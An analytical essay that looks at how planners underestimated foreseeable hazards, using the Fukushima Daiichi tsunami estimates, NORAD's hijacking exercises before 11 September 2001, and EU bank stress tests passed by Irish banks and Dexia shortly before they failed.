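The natural ground at Fukushima Daiichi was 30 to 35 metres above sea level. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) dug it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, mainly to save on pumping cooling water from the sea. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres. These heights come from the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a technical study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also traces how the expected tsunami grew:

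| Year | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Level at a port 50 km away during the 1960 Chilean tsunami |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2008 | 8.4 to 10.2 m in front of the reactors, 15.7 m at the southern end of the site | Trial calculation with a large earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima |
| 2008–2009 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Trial calculation based on the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 |
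| 2009 | 6.1 m | Standard method with newer data on the seabed and tides |
| 2011 | 13.1 m, reaching 15.5 m on the site | The actual tsunami |

The first figure, 3.1 metres, was an observed height. International practice in the 1960s and 1970s was to take the largest earthquake on record, increase its magnitude, and assume that it struck at the point closest to the plant. Fukushima's designers did not do this, and their figure was still the licensed design basis in 2011.

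The standard method of 2002 was more sophisticated. TEPCO ran 145 simulations with it, varying the position, depth and angle of the faults. But the method set where earthquakes could start based on where they had started before. Nobody had recorded a large earthquake in the stretch of the Japan Trench opposite Fukushima, so no simulation would include one there, however many TEPCO ran.

The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion disagreed with that assumption, having concluded in 2002 that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO modelled such an earthquake, based on one that had struck further north in 1896, and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

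### Why TEPCO did not act

In July 2008, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, chose to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers examine the estimate instead of ordering protective work, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The review was still under way when the tsunami struck.

The IAEA lists several reasons TEPCO had for waiting. No large earthquake was on record off Fukushima, and neither the standard method used across the industry nor the local governments assumed one. The national disaster council had considered the headquarters' proposal and decided not to use it. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench was credible, and the Jogan tsunami needed more research. In 2006 TEPCO had also tried a probabilistic method, still under development, which put the chance of a tsunami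 above 10 metres at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. TEPCO did not treat this as a real frequency. If the estimate had been right, such a tsunami would have been too rare to fall under even the French target of 2013.

These were respectable reasons to doubt the figure of 15.7 metres, but much weaker reasons to do nothing while experts studied it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* points out that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the higher estimates, and that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not require any. TEPCO had raised the motors of some pumps to suit the standard estimates, but had done nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators. It had already made buildings watertight at Fukushima Daini, its plant 10 kilometres away, because of the 2002 estimate there. It could have done the same at Daiichi before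 the argument about the trench was settled.

Japanese law did not require operators to reassess flood risk at existing plants, and according to Japanese accounts NISA had no power to change a plant's design basis, though it could still ask questions. Miyasaka describes a meeting in June 2009 at which an expert asked why TEPCO's interim safety report ignored the Jogan tsunami. TEPCO replied that there was not much sign of damage, and NISA's officials put the matter off until the final report. Four days before the earthquake, TEPCO told NISA that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres.

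### The tsunami, and two plants that withstood it

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 and cut the plant's outside power. The emergency generators started as designed. The first wave came about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls held it back. Ten minutes later, a much larger wave flooded the seawater pumps, the buildings and the electrical equipment on their lower floors. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, so the operators could no longer read the instruments, and they had no written procedure for this. Only one generator, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, kept working.

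Under Japan's design guide, engineers did not need to consider a long loss of alternating current, on the assumption that workers would soon repair the power lines or generators. At Fukushima, outside power did not return to Units 1 and 2 for nine days.

The match between 15.7 metres and the water that arrived is partly a coincidence. TEPCO had assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, and the actual earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released about eleven times as much energy. The IAEA reports that waves from different parts of the long rupture reached Daiichi almost together and reinforced each other, which nobody had foreseen. But TEPCO did not need the exact height to see the danger, because water above 10 metres would reach the main buildings, and even the lower trial results were high enough to flood pumps standing at 4 metres.

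The tsunami reached 13.8 metres at Onagawa, a plant 120 kilometres to the north, slightly higher than in front of Daiichi's reactors, but Onagawa shut down safely. In 1970 its owner, Tohoku Electric, had estimated a tsunami of only 2 to 3 metres, using the same sort of historical records as TEPCO. But it put the main buildings at 14.8 metres, a large enough margin to protect the plant even though the first estimate was far too low. The company later revised its estimate to 9.1 metres and then to 13.6, both still below the level of the buildings. Its engineers had more reason to be careful than TEPCO's, since that coast had a history of great tsunamis and its narrow inlets amplify waves.

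At Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, the standard method had given a tsunami height of 4.88 metres. Officials in Ibaraki Prefecture noticed that their new tsunami map showed more water at the plant than it was designed for. The operator recalculated, got 5.72 metres, and raised the wall around its seawater pumps. The tsunami there reached 5.4 metres, above the old estimate but below the new one, and Miyasaka credits the work with keeping cooling pumps running. The prefecture had made the map to protect the public and used its own assumptions about earthquakes, so the map provided a check on the industry's method.

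### Foreseeability in the Japanese courts

In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court finalised the acquittal of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence. Prosecutors had blamed them for the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients who had to evacuate. AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025) describes the case as the only criminal trial over the accident. According to Newsday, the court held that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable.

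Shareholders had meanwhile sued former executives, arguing that they should have prevented the disaster, for example by putting an emergency power source on higher ground. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.3 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). According to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), the High Court did not regard the experts' long-term predictions as "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures. The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court (U.S.-Asia Law Institute, *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*).

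The District Court found that the government's 2002 assessment had considerable scientific reliability. But the court that first acquitted the executives in 2019 had doubted that the assessment was objectively reliable, according to *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group on nuclear power.

Neither of the 2025 rulings shows that the plant's design basis was adequate. A court decides whether particular people should have expected the event strongly enough to deserve punishment or owe damages, whereas a design basis is supposed to include events that nobody expects to see. An engineer who protects a plant against a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year will almost certainly not see one there before retiring, and most people would call that flood unforeseeable if it came.

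### Why Blayais did not change practice worldwide

Eleven years before Fukushima, the flood at Blayais showed that water could disable several safety systems at once, at more than one reactor, while a storm cut the power lines and the roads. The IAEA took account of the flood in a new guide on flood hazards, issued in 2003. But IAEA guides do not bind governments, and Japan had not asked for an international review of how it assessed these hazards.

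Miyasaka, a former employee of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, complains that Japanese nuclear journals and reports rarely mentioned the Blayais flood, or the tsunami that flooded a pump motor at India's Madras plant in 2004. Japanese experts had concluded in 1993 that a total power failure was less likely in Japan than elsewhere because its power supplies were so reliable, and anyone who believed this had little reason to study a near miss in France.

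The good outcome at Blayais and the fact that a storm caused the flood probably mattered too. France took the flood as evidence against its own rule and corrected the rule. Japanese guidelines treated tsunamis as a side effect of earthquakes, so a storm flood on the Gironde could easily have seemed irrelevant in Japan, although the water's route through trenches, doors and basements did not depend on what had driven it ashore.

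TEPCO learned from the 2007 earthquake that damaged its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. It built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Daiichi, which opened in July 2010 and became the base for the response to the March 2011 disaster. A broken fire main had also flooded part of a reactor building at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but this did not lead TEPCO to protect the generators at Daiichi from water.

Some observers blame the company's culture. International House of Japan (2026) quotes a 2014 report in which the US National Research Council called the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor. That may be right, but it is easy to say after an accident. The lack of a legal duty to reassess old plants is a more specific explanation, and a government can create that duty.

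### Planning for more water than the design allows

After 2011, European regulators had nuclear operators carry out stress tests. The engineers raised the assumed hazard beyond the design basis to find the point at which something essential would fail, which the bank tests did not do. They call this point a cliff edge, because a few more centimetres of water can flood a dry plant and cut its power.

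EDF's tests in France included higher floods, heavier rain, blocked drains, and tanks or basins that break in an earthquake stronger than the design allows for. In the flood scenarios, some plants stayed dry, while others had up to about two metres of water around the reactor buildings. The rain scenarios produced only centimetres of water, which EDF compared with the height of the door sills. ASN objected that the uncertainties were too large for EDF to calculate its margins to the nearest centimetre.

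ASN also found that, even after the long review that followed Blayais, some plants could lose all electrical power at water levels close to those in the existing safety requirements. ASN itself credited that review with a high level of protection. The reviewers had greatly improved the list of floods, but the list could not show what would happen if water rose slightly above the highest level on it.

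The regulator therefore required a "hard core" at each plant, a limited set of reinforced equipment and emergency arrangements. The hard core must keep the basic safety functions working through natural events more extreme than the design basis, and through a very long loss of power or cooling water affecting every reactor on the site.

The United States took a similar approach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first ordered operators to prepare strategies for events beyond the design basis, then made this a general requirement in August 2019 under 10 CFR 50.155, according to the NRC's *Section 7. Fukushima Issues*. Operators must assume that a plant has lost all alternating current and its normal access to cooling water, and show how they would keep the fuel cool. They do not have to predict which natural disaster would cause this.

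A plan that starts from the loss of power depends less on an estimate of the highest possible wave. It still needs some estimate, because the emergency pumps and generators must survive whatever disabled the others. In November 2011 EDF promised to check the protection of its hard-core equipment against longer rainfall and poorer drainage than the existing standards assumed, which still required someone to decide how far to exceed those standards.

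## Filling in the assumptions: hijacking exercises before September 2001

The engineers at Fukushima planned for a tsunami, but for one that was too small. American officials came closer to anticipating the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the two years before the attacks, military staff rehearsed responses to hijacked airliners used as weapons, and one of the imagined targets was the World Trade Center. Their scenarios were wrong mainly about where the plane would come from, who would be flying it, and how long everyone would have to react.

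On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four domestic airliners that had left Boston, Newark and Washington. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after passengers and crew fought back. Almost 3,000 people died.

Two organisations dealt with hijacked planes in American airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran civil air traffic control, while the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command set up in the 1950s to intercept Soviet bombers, had the fighters. By 2001 NORAD had fourteen fighters on alert at seven bases across the continental United States, compared with a total of about 1,200 interceptors in 1960, according to Jones (2011) in *The First 109 Minutes*, an Air Force history of the September 11 attacks.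 A former director of the Air National Guard, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Return of NORAD*, recalled that seven bases had seemed adequate for "the outward threat".

### What officials rehearsed and what they rejected

NORAD's drills became widely known in April 2004, when USA Today reported them a few days after President George W. Bush had said that nobody in his government could envision planes flying into buildings on such a scale. *Bush Administration's Misstatement of the Day* (Schakowsky, 2004), a press release by a Democratic member of Congress, reprinted the article. Besides the drill aimed at the World Trade Center, the article describes a mock shootdown, over the Atlantic, of a jet supposedly carrying chemical poisons. NORAD confirmed in a written statement that it had held such hijacking exercises, and said they were regional. Staff had used them to practise detecting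 and identifying planes, launching and intercepting, following hijack procedures, and coordinating with other agencies.

Accounts differ on how realistic the drills were. According to NORAD's statement, many types of civilian and military aircraft stood in for the hijacked planes. Miles Kara, who worked on the staff of the official inquiry into the attacks, writes in *9-11* (2009) that NORAD's exercises generally included a hijacking, but only on paper. Both could be right if the statement is about regional drills and Kara mainly means the large annual exercises, but neither account is detailed enough to confirm this.

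In April 2001 NORAD asked for a similar event to be included in an exercise run by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Terrorists would hijack a commercial airliner and fly it into the Pentagon. A press report, *Pentagon crash 'too unrealistic'*, quotes a military spokesman as saying that planners rejected the idea because it "would have become a whole exercise in and of itself". The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004 that the exercise was mainly about a war in Korea, and that planners had also thought the idea too unrealistic. The first reason is an ordinary one, since an attack on the Pentagon would have distracted participants from the Korean scenario. The imagined airliner was coming from overseas, so the exercise would not have rehearsed the warning time available on September 11, even though it had the right target.

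Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, had run a paper exercise in 1998 that avoided this mistake. In his scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Clarke already believed that the capital's air defences were inadequate and wanted to show others. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters from Langley, an air base in Virginia, but would have to ask the President for rules of engagement, the orders that tell pilots when they may fire, and there was no mechanism for doing that. The meeting ended without a clear solution.

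This was a good result for a cheap exercise, because it identified a specific gap that somebody could have closed. But Clarke's scenario gave the officials the hijacked plane's identity and destination, which they had to find out for themselves in 2001.

NORAD had planned at least one drill with hijackings inside the United States. In July 2001 its staff prepared a scenario with two hijacked jets from airports in Utah and Washington State, which fighters would escort to airfields in British Columbia and Alaska. NORAD ran the drill after the attacks, with more than 1,500 people taking part, according to the Associated Press' *Hijacking drill tests US response*. So its planners could imagine both a domestic hijacking and hijackers who meant to crash, but nothing in NORAD's statement indicates that they had combined the two.

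### The hijacking everyone expected

Both agencies had written procedures for a hijacking. The pilot would tell the air traffic controller by radio or by setting code 7500 on the transponder, the device that sends a plane's identity and altitude to controllers. The controller would confirm this with the pilot and tell a supervisor, and the news would go up through the region to FAA headquarters. There a hijack coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a military escort. The command centre would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the order would go down through NORAD to the sector responsible for that part of the country.

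Fighters escorting a hijacked airliner were to fly five miles behind it, report anything unusual, and help with search and rescue if it crashed. The procedures did not include stopping the airliner. One base commander told interviewers that military staff used to joke that the real purpose of an escort was to mark where the wreckage fell.

Jones and the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement from June 2004, both list assumptions behind the procedures. Together with the one in NORAD's own drills, the main ones were:

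- The plane would come from abroad.
- Its pilots would stay at the controls and find a way to signal, since hijackers could not fly an airliner themselves.
- The transponder would keep working.
- The hijackers would want to negotiate, and to survive.
- There would be time for a request to climb the chain of command and for the answer to come back down.

Past hijackings supported most of these assumptions. The last one before September 2001 to involve both air traffic controllers and the military was in February 1993, when a man with a starting pistol diverted a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to New York. The commander of NORAD's north-eastern sector learned of it from a news broadcast. The White House opposed using the sector's fighters, then changed its mind several hours later, and it took more than six hours to get the first ones behind the plane. These delays did no harm, because the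 pilot was still flying the plane and had an ocean to cross. The hijacker surrendered after landing. One member of the sector's staff remembered it as a "very easy scenario", because they practised for that kind of hijacking every week.

The FAA taught its controllers to expect the pilot to signal a hijacking. Its training and the airlines' training for their crews both assumed that the hijacker wanted to survive.

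### The four flights

NORAD's Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), at Rome in New York State, was responsible for the airspace in which all four hijackings took place. It had two pairs of fighters on alert, one at Otis in Massachusetts and the other at Langley. Jones summarises the Commission's findings on when the FAA alerted the sector:

| Flight | First sign of trouble | FAA believes flight in distress | FAA tells NEADS | Crash | Warning |
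|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | about 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:37:52 | 8:46:25 | 8 min 33 s |
| United 175 | 8:47 | 8:53 to 8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03:11 | 11 s |
| American 77 | 8:54 | 8:56 to 9:00 | 9:34 (as missing) | 9:37:46 | 3 min 46 s |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | none |

Added together, the first three warnings come to twelve and a half minutes.

All four flights began at American airports, so the hijackers had no ocean to cross. American 11 hit the north tower about 32 minutes after its last routine contact with a controller. A few weeks later, General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, compared the attacks with an earlier drill in which a hijacked plane hit a prominent American target. The plane in the drill had come from a foreign airport, which gave the fighters more time, the Associated Press' *NORAD Trained for Hijacking Event Before Terrorist Attacks* (2001) reported.

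The hijackers killed or disabled the pilots early on, so nobody sent hijack code 7500. The controller handling American 11 realised what had happened only when he heard a hijacker on the radio telling people not to move. Without such a transmission, a controller knew only that a plane had stopped answering or left its course, which usually meant bad weather or faulty equipment. Controllers normally spent several minutes trying to reach the pilot, the airline and other planes nearby before raising a wider alarm.

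On three of the planes, the hijackers switched off the transponder. Controllers could still look for a raw radar echo, but an echo does not identify the plane or give its altitude. Colonel Robert Marr, who commanded NEADS, later described how his staff estimated where American 11 should be and found an unidentified green dot, which vanished almost at once (*Exercise Jump-Starts Response to Attacks*). When NEADS ordered the Otis fighters to take off, it had no destination to give them. United 175 kept its transponder on but changed the code. Its controller took about four minutes to notice, because he was still searching for American 11, which had already crashed.

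Jones argues that the attackers controlled the people on board by using the long-held expectation that hijackers wanted to bargain. A hijacker on American 11 told the passengers that they would be all right if they stayed quiet, and that the plane was returning to the airport.

Some staff quickly saw that the chain of command was too slow. Managers at the FAA's Boston centre informed their superiors but also telephoned NEADS directly, and General Larry Arnold told Marr, his subordinate, to launch first and get permission later. The Otis fighters still took off about six minutes after American 11 crashed. At the New York centre, a manager tried to report the second hijacking to regional managers, but they were discussing a hijacked plane and refused to be disturbed.

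The FAA had been concerned about American 77 for more than half an hour before NEADS learned that the plane was missing, in a call that NEADS itself had made about a different aircraft. By then the FAA had also passed on a mistaken report that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. At 9:24 NEADS launched fighters from Langley to intercept American 11, which had hit the World Trade Center 38 minutes earlier.

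The Commission's staff judged the hijacking protocol "unsuited in every respect" to the attack. Jones thinks they were probably right that following it more closely would not have helped intercept the planes.

### What the north-eastern sector practised that week

When Boston called, NEADS was in the middle of Vigilant Guardian, an annual NORAD exercise. Marr had described it in an email as a command-post exercise on the transition to wartime operations. A simulation cell played the FAA and other outside organisations. Kara obtained the sector's recordings from 3 to 11 September and described them in a series of articles. The first day's file is an empty placeholder, and the next two days consist mostly of combat evaluations and checks. The main air defence scenarios come after that:

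| Date | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | A military transport plane behaves strangely and sends a distress call | Simulated fighters escort it to a base |
| 7 September | A Russian airliner defects | Fighters escort it to an airfield away from New York |
| 8 September | A suspected drug flight from Bermuda heads for Philadelphia | Staff follow counter-narcotics procedures |
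| 9 September | Two terrorists carry a bomb on a United flight from London | It lands at Bangor, Maine, and explodes |
| 10 September | Cubans seeking asylum hijack an airliner and ask for New York | The south-eastern sector resolves it first |
| 10 September | A Russian airliner leaves its course and heads for Boston without answering | Permission to intercept takes over an hour |
| 10 September | A fighter pilot shoots his wingman and threatens other aircraft | Staff receive authority to shoot him down, then lose it when he is over a populated area |
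| 11 September, about 3 am | A Coast Guard plane on the west coast does not respond | Fighters identify it |

The recordings show that staff were focused on the sea. On 10 September a supervisor told a radar tracker that anything over water was of interest but planes over land were not. Kara explains that under NORAD policy, any commercial flight that started in the continental United States with its transponder on counted as friendly.

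They also show some good judgement. In the bomb scenario, the simulated FAA said that this was not a hijacking. Technicians questioned that, and the officer in charge told them to work through the hijack checklist anyway. But these scenarios gave NEADS no practice at finding a hijacked plane that nobody had reported, because the simulation cell telephoned when the script required it. In the bomb scenario, the simulated FBI had named the flight, and its pilot was still talking to controllers. The officials of the fictional town below the dam also got no practice at spotting a danger before anyone reported it, since their clock started with the first alert.

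The shootdown authority on 10 September is weak evidence that someone had closed the gap Clarke found in 1998, because the authority concerned a military pilot who had already killed someone, and controllers were simulating the world outside NORAD.

In *9-11*, his summary of the series, Kara writes that NEADS practised "no relevant hijacking or terrorist scenarios" before that morning. This is a fair description of the hijacking scenarios but a harsh one of the Bangor bomb scenario, in which terrorists destroyed an airliner on American soil. He also argues that interceptions repeatedly worked as long as staff had a defined target, and that, given the late warnings, any of the hijacked planes could have been tracked only if Marr and the manager of the FAA's national command centre had been in constant contact. The two men did not know of each other, and the exercise did not connect them.

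That last claim cannot be tested, although the notification times are consistent with part of it. According to Kara, NEADS dealt routinely with the FAA's centres in Boston, New York and Washington. Boston gave the longest warning of the day. The flights with the longest notification delays, American 77 and United 93, were under controllers in Indianapolis and Cleveland.

Some critics believe the exercise confused the people responding to the hijackings. One of Kara's readers quotes a published timeline in which Major Kevin Nasypany, who ran the operations floor and had helped design the exercise, reacts to the first call by saying the hijack wasn't due for another hour. Marr and Arnold also wondered at first whether the hijacking was part of the exercise. On the recording, the sergeant who took Boston's call asked whether it was real and was told within seconds that it was. NEADS put the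 Otis fighters on battle stations less than four minutes after the call.

Kara found no exercise activity on the floor at that time, and the last air defence scenario had finished hours earlier. A simulated radar feed started at about 9:30, and staff switched it off within seconds of an order, probably from Nasypany (Kara). Kara thinks the exercise helped on balance, because it had put extra people in place. He worked on the Commission's account of that morning, so he is partly defending his own work, but the recordings support what he says about the confusion, which seems to have been brief.

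### Was it a failure of imagination?

The 9/11 Commission found that the attacks revealed failures in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The policy failure it describes is mainly that two presidents took al-Qaeda seriously but did nothing on the scale of the danger. On capabilities, the Commission argues that the government relied on institutions left over from the Cold War, including an air defence that faced outward. The management failures it describes involved information that did not reach the people who needed it. For example, the acting director of the FBI learned only on 11 September that his agents had arrested an Islamic extremist who was taking flying lessons.

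The imagination finding is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the report, in which the Commission also described a suicide hijacking as "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office wrote a paper on hijacking threats from Osama bin Laden that included a suicide operation among its scenarios. In the spring of 2001 the FAA sent airlines and airports a presentation that mentioned the possibility again. It warned that a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably choose a domestic flight. Jones points out that the Commission left this detail to an endnote. A lawyer at the Justice Department had meanwhile studied the legal problems of shooting down an American airliner, apparently on his own initiative.

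The Commission does have some good evidence for a failure of imagination, though. The FAA's analysts called a suicide hijacking a last resort because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners. They assumed that al-Qaeda had the same motive as earlier hijackers, even though it was already using suicide bombers in trucks. The scale of the attack also surprised people who had been worried about one. A week before the attack, which killed thousands, Clarke asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to picture the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans.

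So "failure of imagination" fits the details of an attack with a hijacked plane better than the idea of one. Many officials had thought of a hijacked plane as a weapon, but few had asked how the hijackers would get control, what controllers would see on their screens, or who would telephone whom. The Commission similarly describes the challenge as fleshing out and testing the scenarios, then turning them into action. That work belongs to a planning staff and requires more persistence than imagination.

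NORAD and the Commission emphasised different parts of this record. NORAD's statement to USA Today stressed the range of skills its people had practised, and the newspaper used the drills to show that at least one part of the government had thought such attacks worth examining. The Commission's passage on NORAD agrees that NORAD's staff had imagined aircraft being used as weapons, but stresses that they expected the aircraft to come from overseas and had no intelligence of an actual threat. The passage mentions the rejected Pentagon proposal but not the drill aimed at the World Trade Center. Eberhart's view was closer to the Commission's. He told the newspaper that the events of 11 September "were never anticipated or exercised", which was true of the whole sequence of events but not of the crash itself.

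### Four steps for making imagination routine

The Commission did not want to depend on a few imaginative people. Clarke credited his own concern about aircraft more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings, which is hardly a method. The Commission looked instead to the techniques that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor to avoid another surprise attack, and found four common elements. It then compared them with what officials had done about aircraft as weapons, in particular the CIA's Counterterrorist Center:

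1. **Think about how an enemy might attack.** The Center did not analyse the use of aircraft as weapons from the attackers' point of view. The Commission believes that this would soon have drawn attention to the main constraint, finding someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet.
2. **Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.** The Center drew up no list for this method. Suspected terrorists training to fly large jets could have been on it.
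3. **Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.** Nobody asked for it. In August 2001 the CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, and it had no effect on warnings.
4. **Adopt defences, or at least arrange for earlier warning.** Neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts examined the defences inside an aircraft or against one under terrorist control.

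The Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". It made an exception for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where analysts had studied al-Qaeda's efforts.

Hindsight makes some of this look easier than it was, as the Commission acknowledges at the start of its chapter by quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, on how clear a signal becomes after the event. Flight training is an obvious sign to anyone who knows how the attack was carried out. To choose that sign beforehand, analysts would have had to select this scenario from a great many others, and the second and third steps depend heavily on that selection. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been just one more speculative theory.

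The fourth step depends on it less. The Commission lists changes that could have come out of a serious study of suicide hijacking, including stronger cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights, searches of passengers flagged by the screening system, and new training for crews and controllers. Several of these would also have helped against an ordinary hijacker, so officials could have justified them without being sure of the motive or the target. They resemble the American rule adopted after Fukushima, which requires nuclear plant operators to plan for a loss of power whatever the cause. The Commission accepts that it would have been hard to win support for a costly change to NORAD's posture before anyone had carried out such an attack, but stronger cockpit doors would have cost much less.

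Even a cockpit door is designed on the assumption that the danger comes from the cabin. But the most plausible explanation for EgyptAir Flight 990's crash into the sea off Massachusetts in 1999 was that one of its own pilots had seized the controls.

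## Setting the pass mark: banks that passed stress tests and then failed

Unlike NORAD's hijacking exercises, bank stress tests have published scores, and some of those scores looked badly wrong within months. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test, and by the end of November both needed more capital as part of an international rescue. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, scored more than twice the pass mark in July 2011 and broke apart that October. Banco Popular, in Spain, kept a respectable capital ratio in the 2016 test and failed in June 2017.

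The regulators had tested whether these banks had enough capital to absorb losses, but not what would happen if depositors and lenders withdrew their money. Such withdrawals contributed to each failure.

### From a recession to a capital ratio

A bank's capital is roughly its assets minus what it owes. Regulators compare this capital with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. For example, a loan to a company may count in full, while a bond from the bank's own government may not count at all.

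capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A stress test is a forward calculation of this ratio:

1. Regulators take each bank's balance sheet on a fixed date and prescribe a shock, such as a two-year recession with given figures for output, unemployment, house prices and interest rates.
2. The bank or its regulator projects losses. For a loan, this is the amount owed, multiplied by the chance of default and by the share the bank would lose. For a bond the bank means to trade, it is a prescribed cut in price, known as a haircut.
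3. They project income over the same period, mainly interest from borrowers minus the cost of the bank's own borrowing.
4. They recalculate the risk-weighted assets, which usually grow in a recession because borrowers become riskier.
5. They divide the remaining capital by the new risk-weighted assets and compare the result with the pass mark.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's tests, reported how each step changed the average ratio of 90 banks in the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011):

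| Component | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ratio at the end of 2010 | 8.9 |
| Income before losses | +3.2 |
| New capital raised | +0.4 |
| Other effects | +0.3 |
| Growth in risk-weighted assets | −1.1 |
| Losses on loans and similar assets | −3.6 |
| Trading losses | −0.4 |
| Ratio at the end of 2012 | 7.7 |

Income offset most of the losses, so an optimistic income forecast can let a weak bank pass. In Europe the banks make these forecasts themselves and supervisors check them. Some banks forecast that they would earn more interest in the simulated crisis, because they would charge customers higher rates without paying much more for funds. The EBA capped their interest income at its 2010 level.

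The pass mark fell from 6 percent in 2010 to 5 percent in 2011, but it was no easier to meet because the 2011 test counted only "core Tier 1" capital. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011) explains that this definition left out most hybrids, securities that are partly debt and absorb losses less well.

### Ireland in 2010

The EBA's predecessor, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), published the results of the 2010 stress test on 23 July. The test's adverse scenario assumed that EU output would not grow in 2010 and would shrink by 0.4 percent in 2011. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) describes such assumptions as extreme, although output had fallen by 4.2 percent in 2009. Seven of the 91 banks tested fell below the pass mark.

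Allied Irish Banks (AIB) scored 6.5 percent, €352 million above the pass mark, according to AIB's *CEBS Stress Test* (2010). Bank of Ireland was €933 million above it, and both banks' shares rose, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. The Central Bank of Ireland announced that neither bank needed more capital than the Central Bank had already demanded in March.

AIB's pass relied on things that had not happened yet. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, pointed out that it assumed the bank would succeed in a €7.4 billion plan to raise capital by the end of the year. AIB's risk-weighted assets were also due to fall by 39 percent, from €121.6 billion to €73.8 billion, presumably because it would sell businesses and transfer property loans to NAMA, the state agency that was taking over such loans. In the adverse scenario, before a further shock to government bonds, AIB's €5.3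 billion of capital was 7.2 percent of the smaller figure. It would have been 4.4 percent of the larger one. (This comparison is only a rough guide, since keeping the assets would have changed the capital too.)

The regulators also prescribed a 12.8 percent haircut for Irish government bonds, but only for those in a bank's trading book, which holds assets it intends to sell. AIB held €4,136 million of these bonds, all in its banking book, which holds assets it expects to keep. A 12.8 percent cut to them would have cost AIB €529 million, more than its €352 million margin. AIB published the exposure with its results, so any analyst could have calculated this that evening.

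On 30 September the Central Bank told AIB to raise another €3 billion, because the discounts on the property loans going to NAMA were larger than it had estimated in March. On 28 November, the day the government agreed a rescue with the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF, the Central Bank set new totals. AIB still had to raise €9.765 billion and Bank of Ireland €2.199 billion, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July* (2010). These sums reflected both newly discovered losses and a higher target ratio, which the Central Bank had raised from 8 percent to at least 12 percent.

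But the losses kept growing. In March 2011 the Central Bank tested the country's four remaining banks again and found that they needed another €24 billion, including €13.3 billion for AIB and €5.2 billion for Bank of Ireland (Reuters' *Ireland says banks need 24 billion euros more capital*).

CEBS had stated that its test did not cover liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash on demand. Depositors and lenders withdrew large sums from Irish banks that autumn, and the banks borrowed from central banks to replace the money. The 2011 retest at least partly addressed this omission. *The Financial Measures Programme Report*, from the Central Bank of Ireland, describes a second review, alongside the capital test, that set funding targets to make the banks less dependent on short-term borrowing.

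### Dexia in 2011

The EBA announced its results on 15 July 2011. Eight of the 90 banks ended below 5 percent, and another 16 between 5 and 6 percent. Both Belgian banks in the sample, Dexia and KBC, stayed above 10 percent in the adverse scenario. Less than three months later, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments promised to guarantee the borrowing of what was left.

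Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which it had to keep renewing. During the summer, lenders became worried about its holdings of southern European government debt and refused to renew their loans. The EBA's scenario made borrowing more expensive but not impossible. In its report, the EBA was particularly concerned about banks that relied on short-term market funding, especially in foreign currencies, so its staff understood the danger even though the score did not reflect it.

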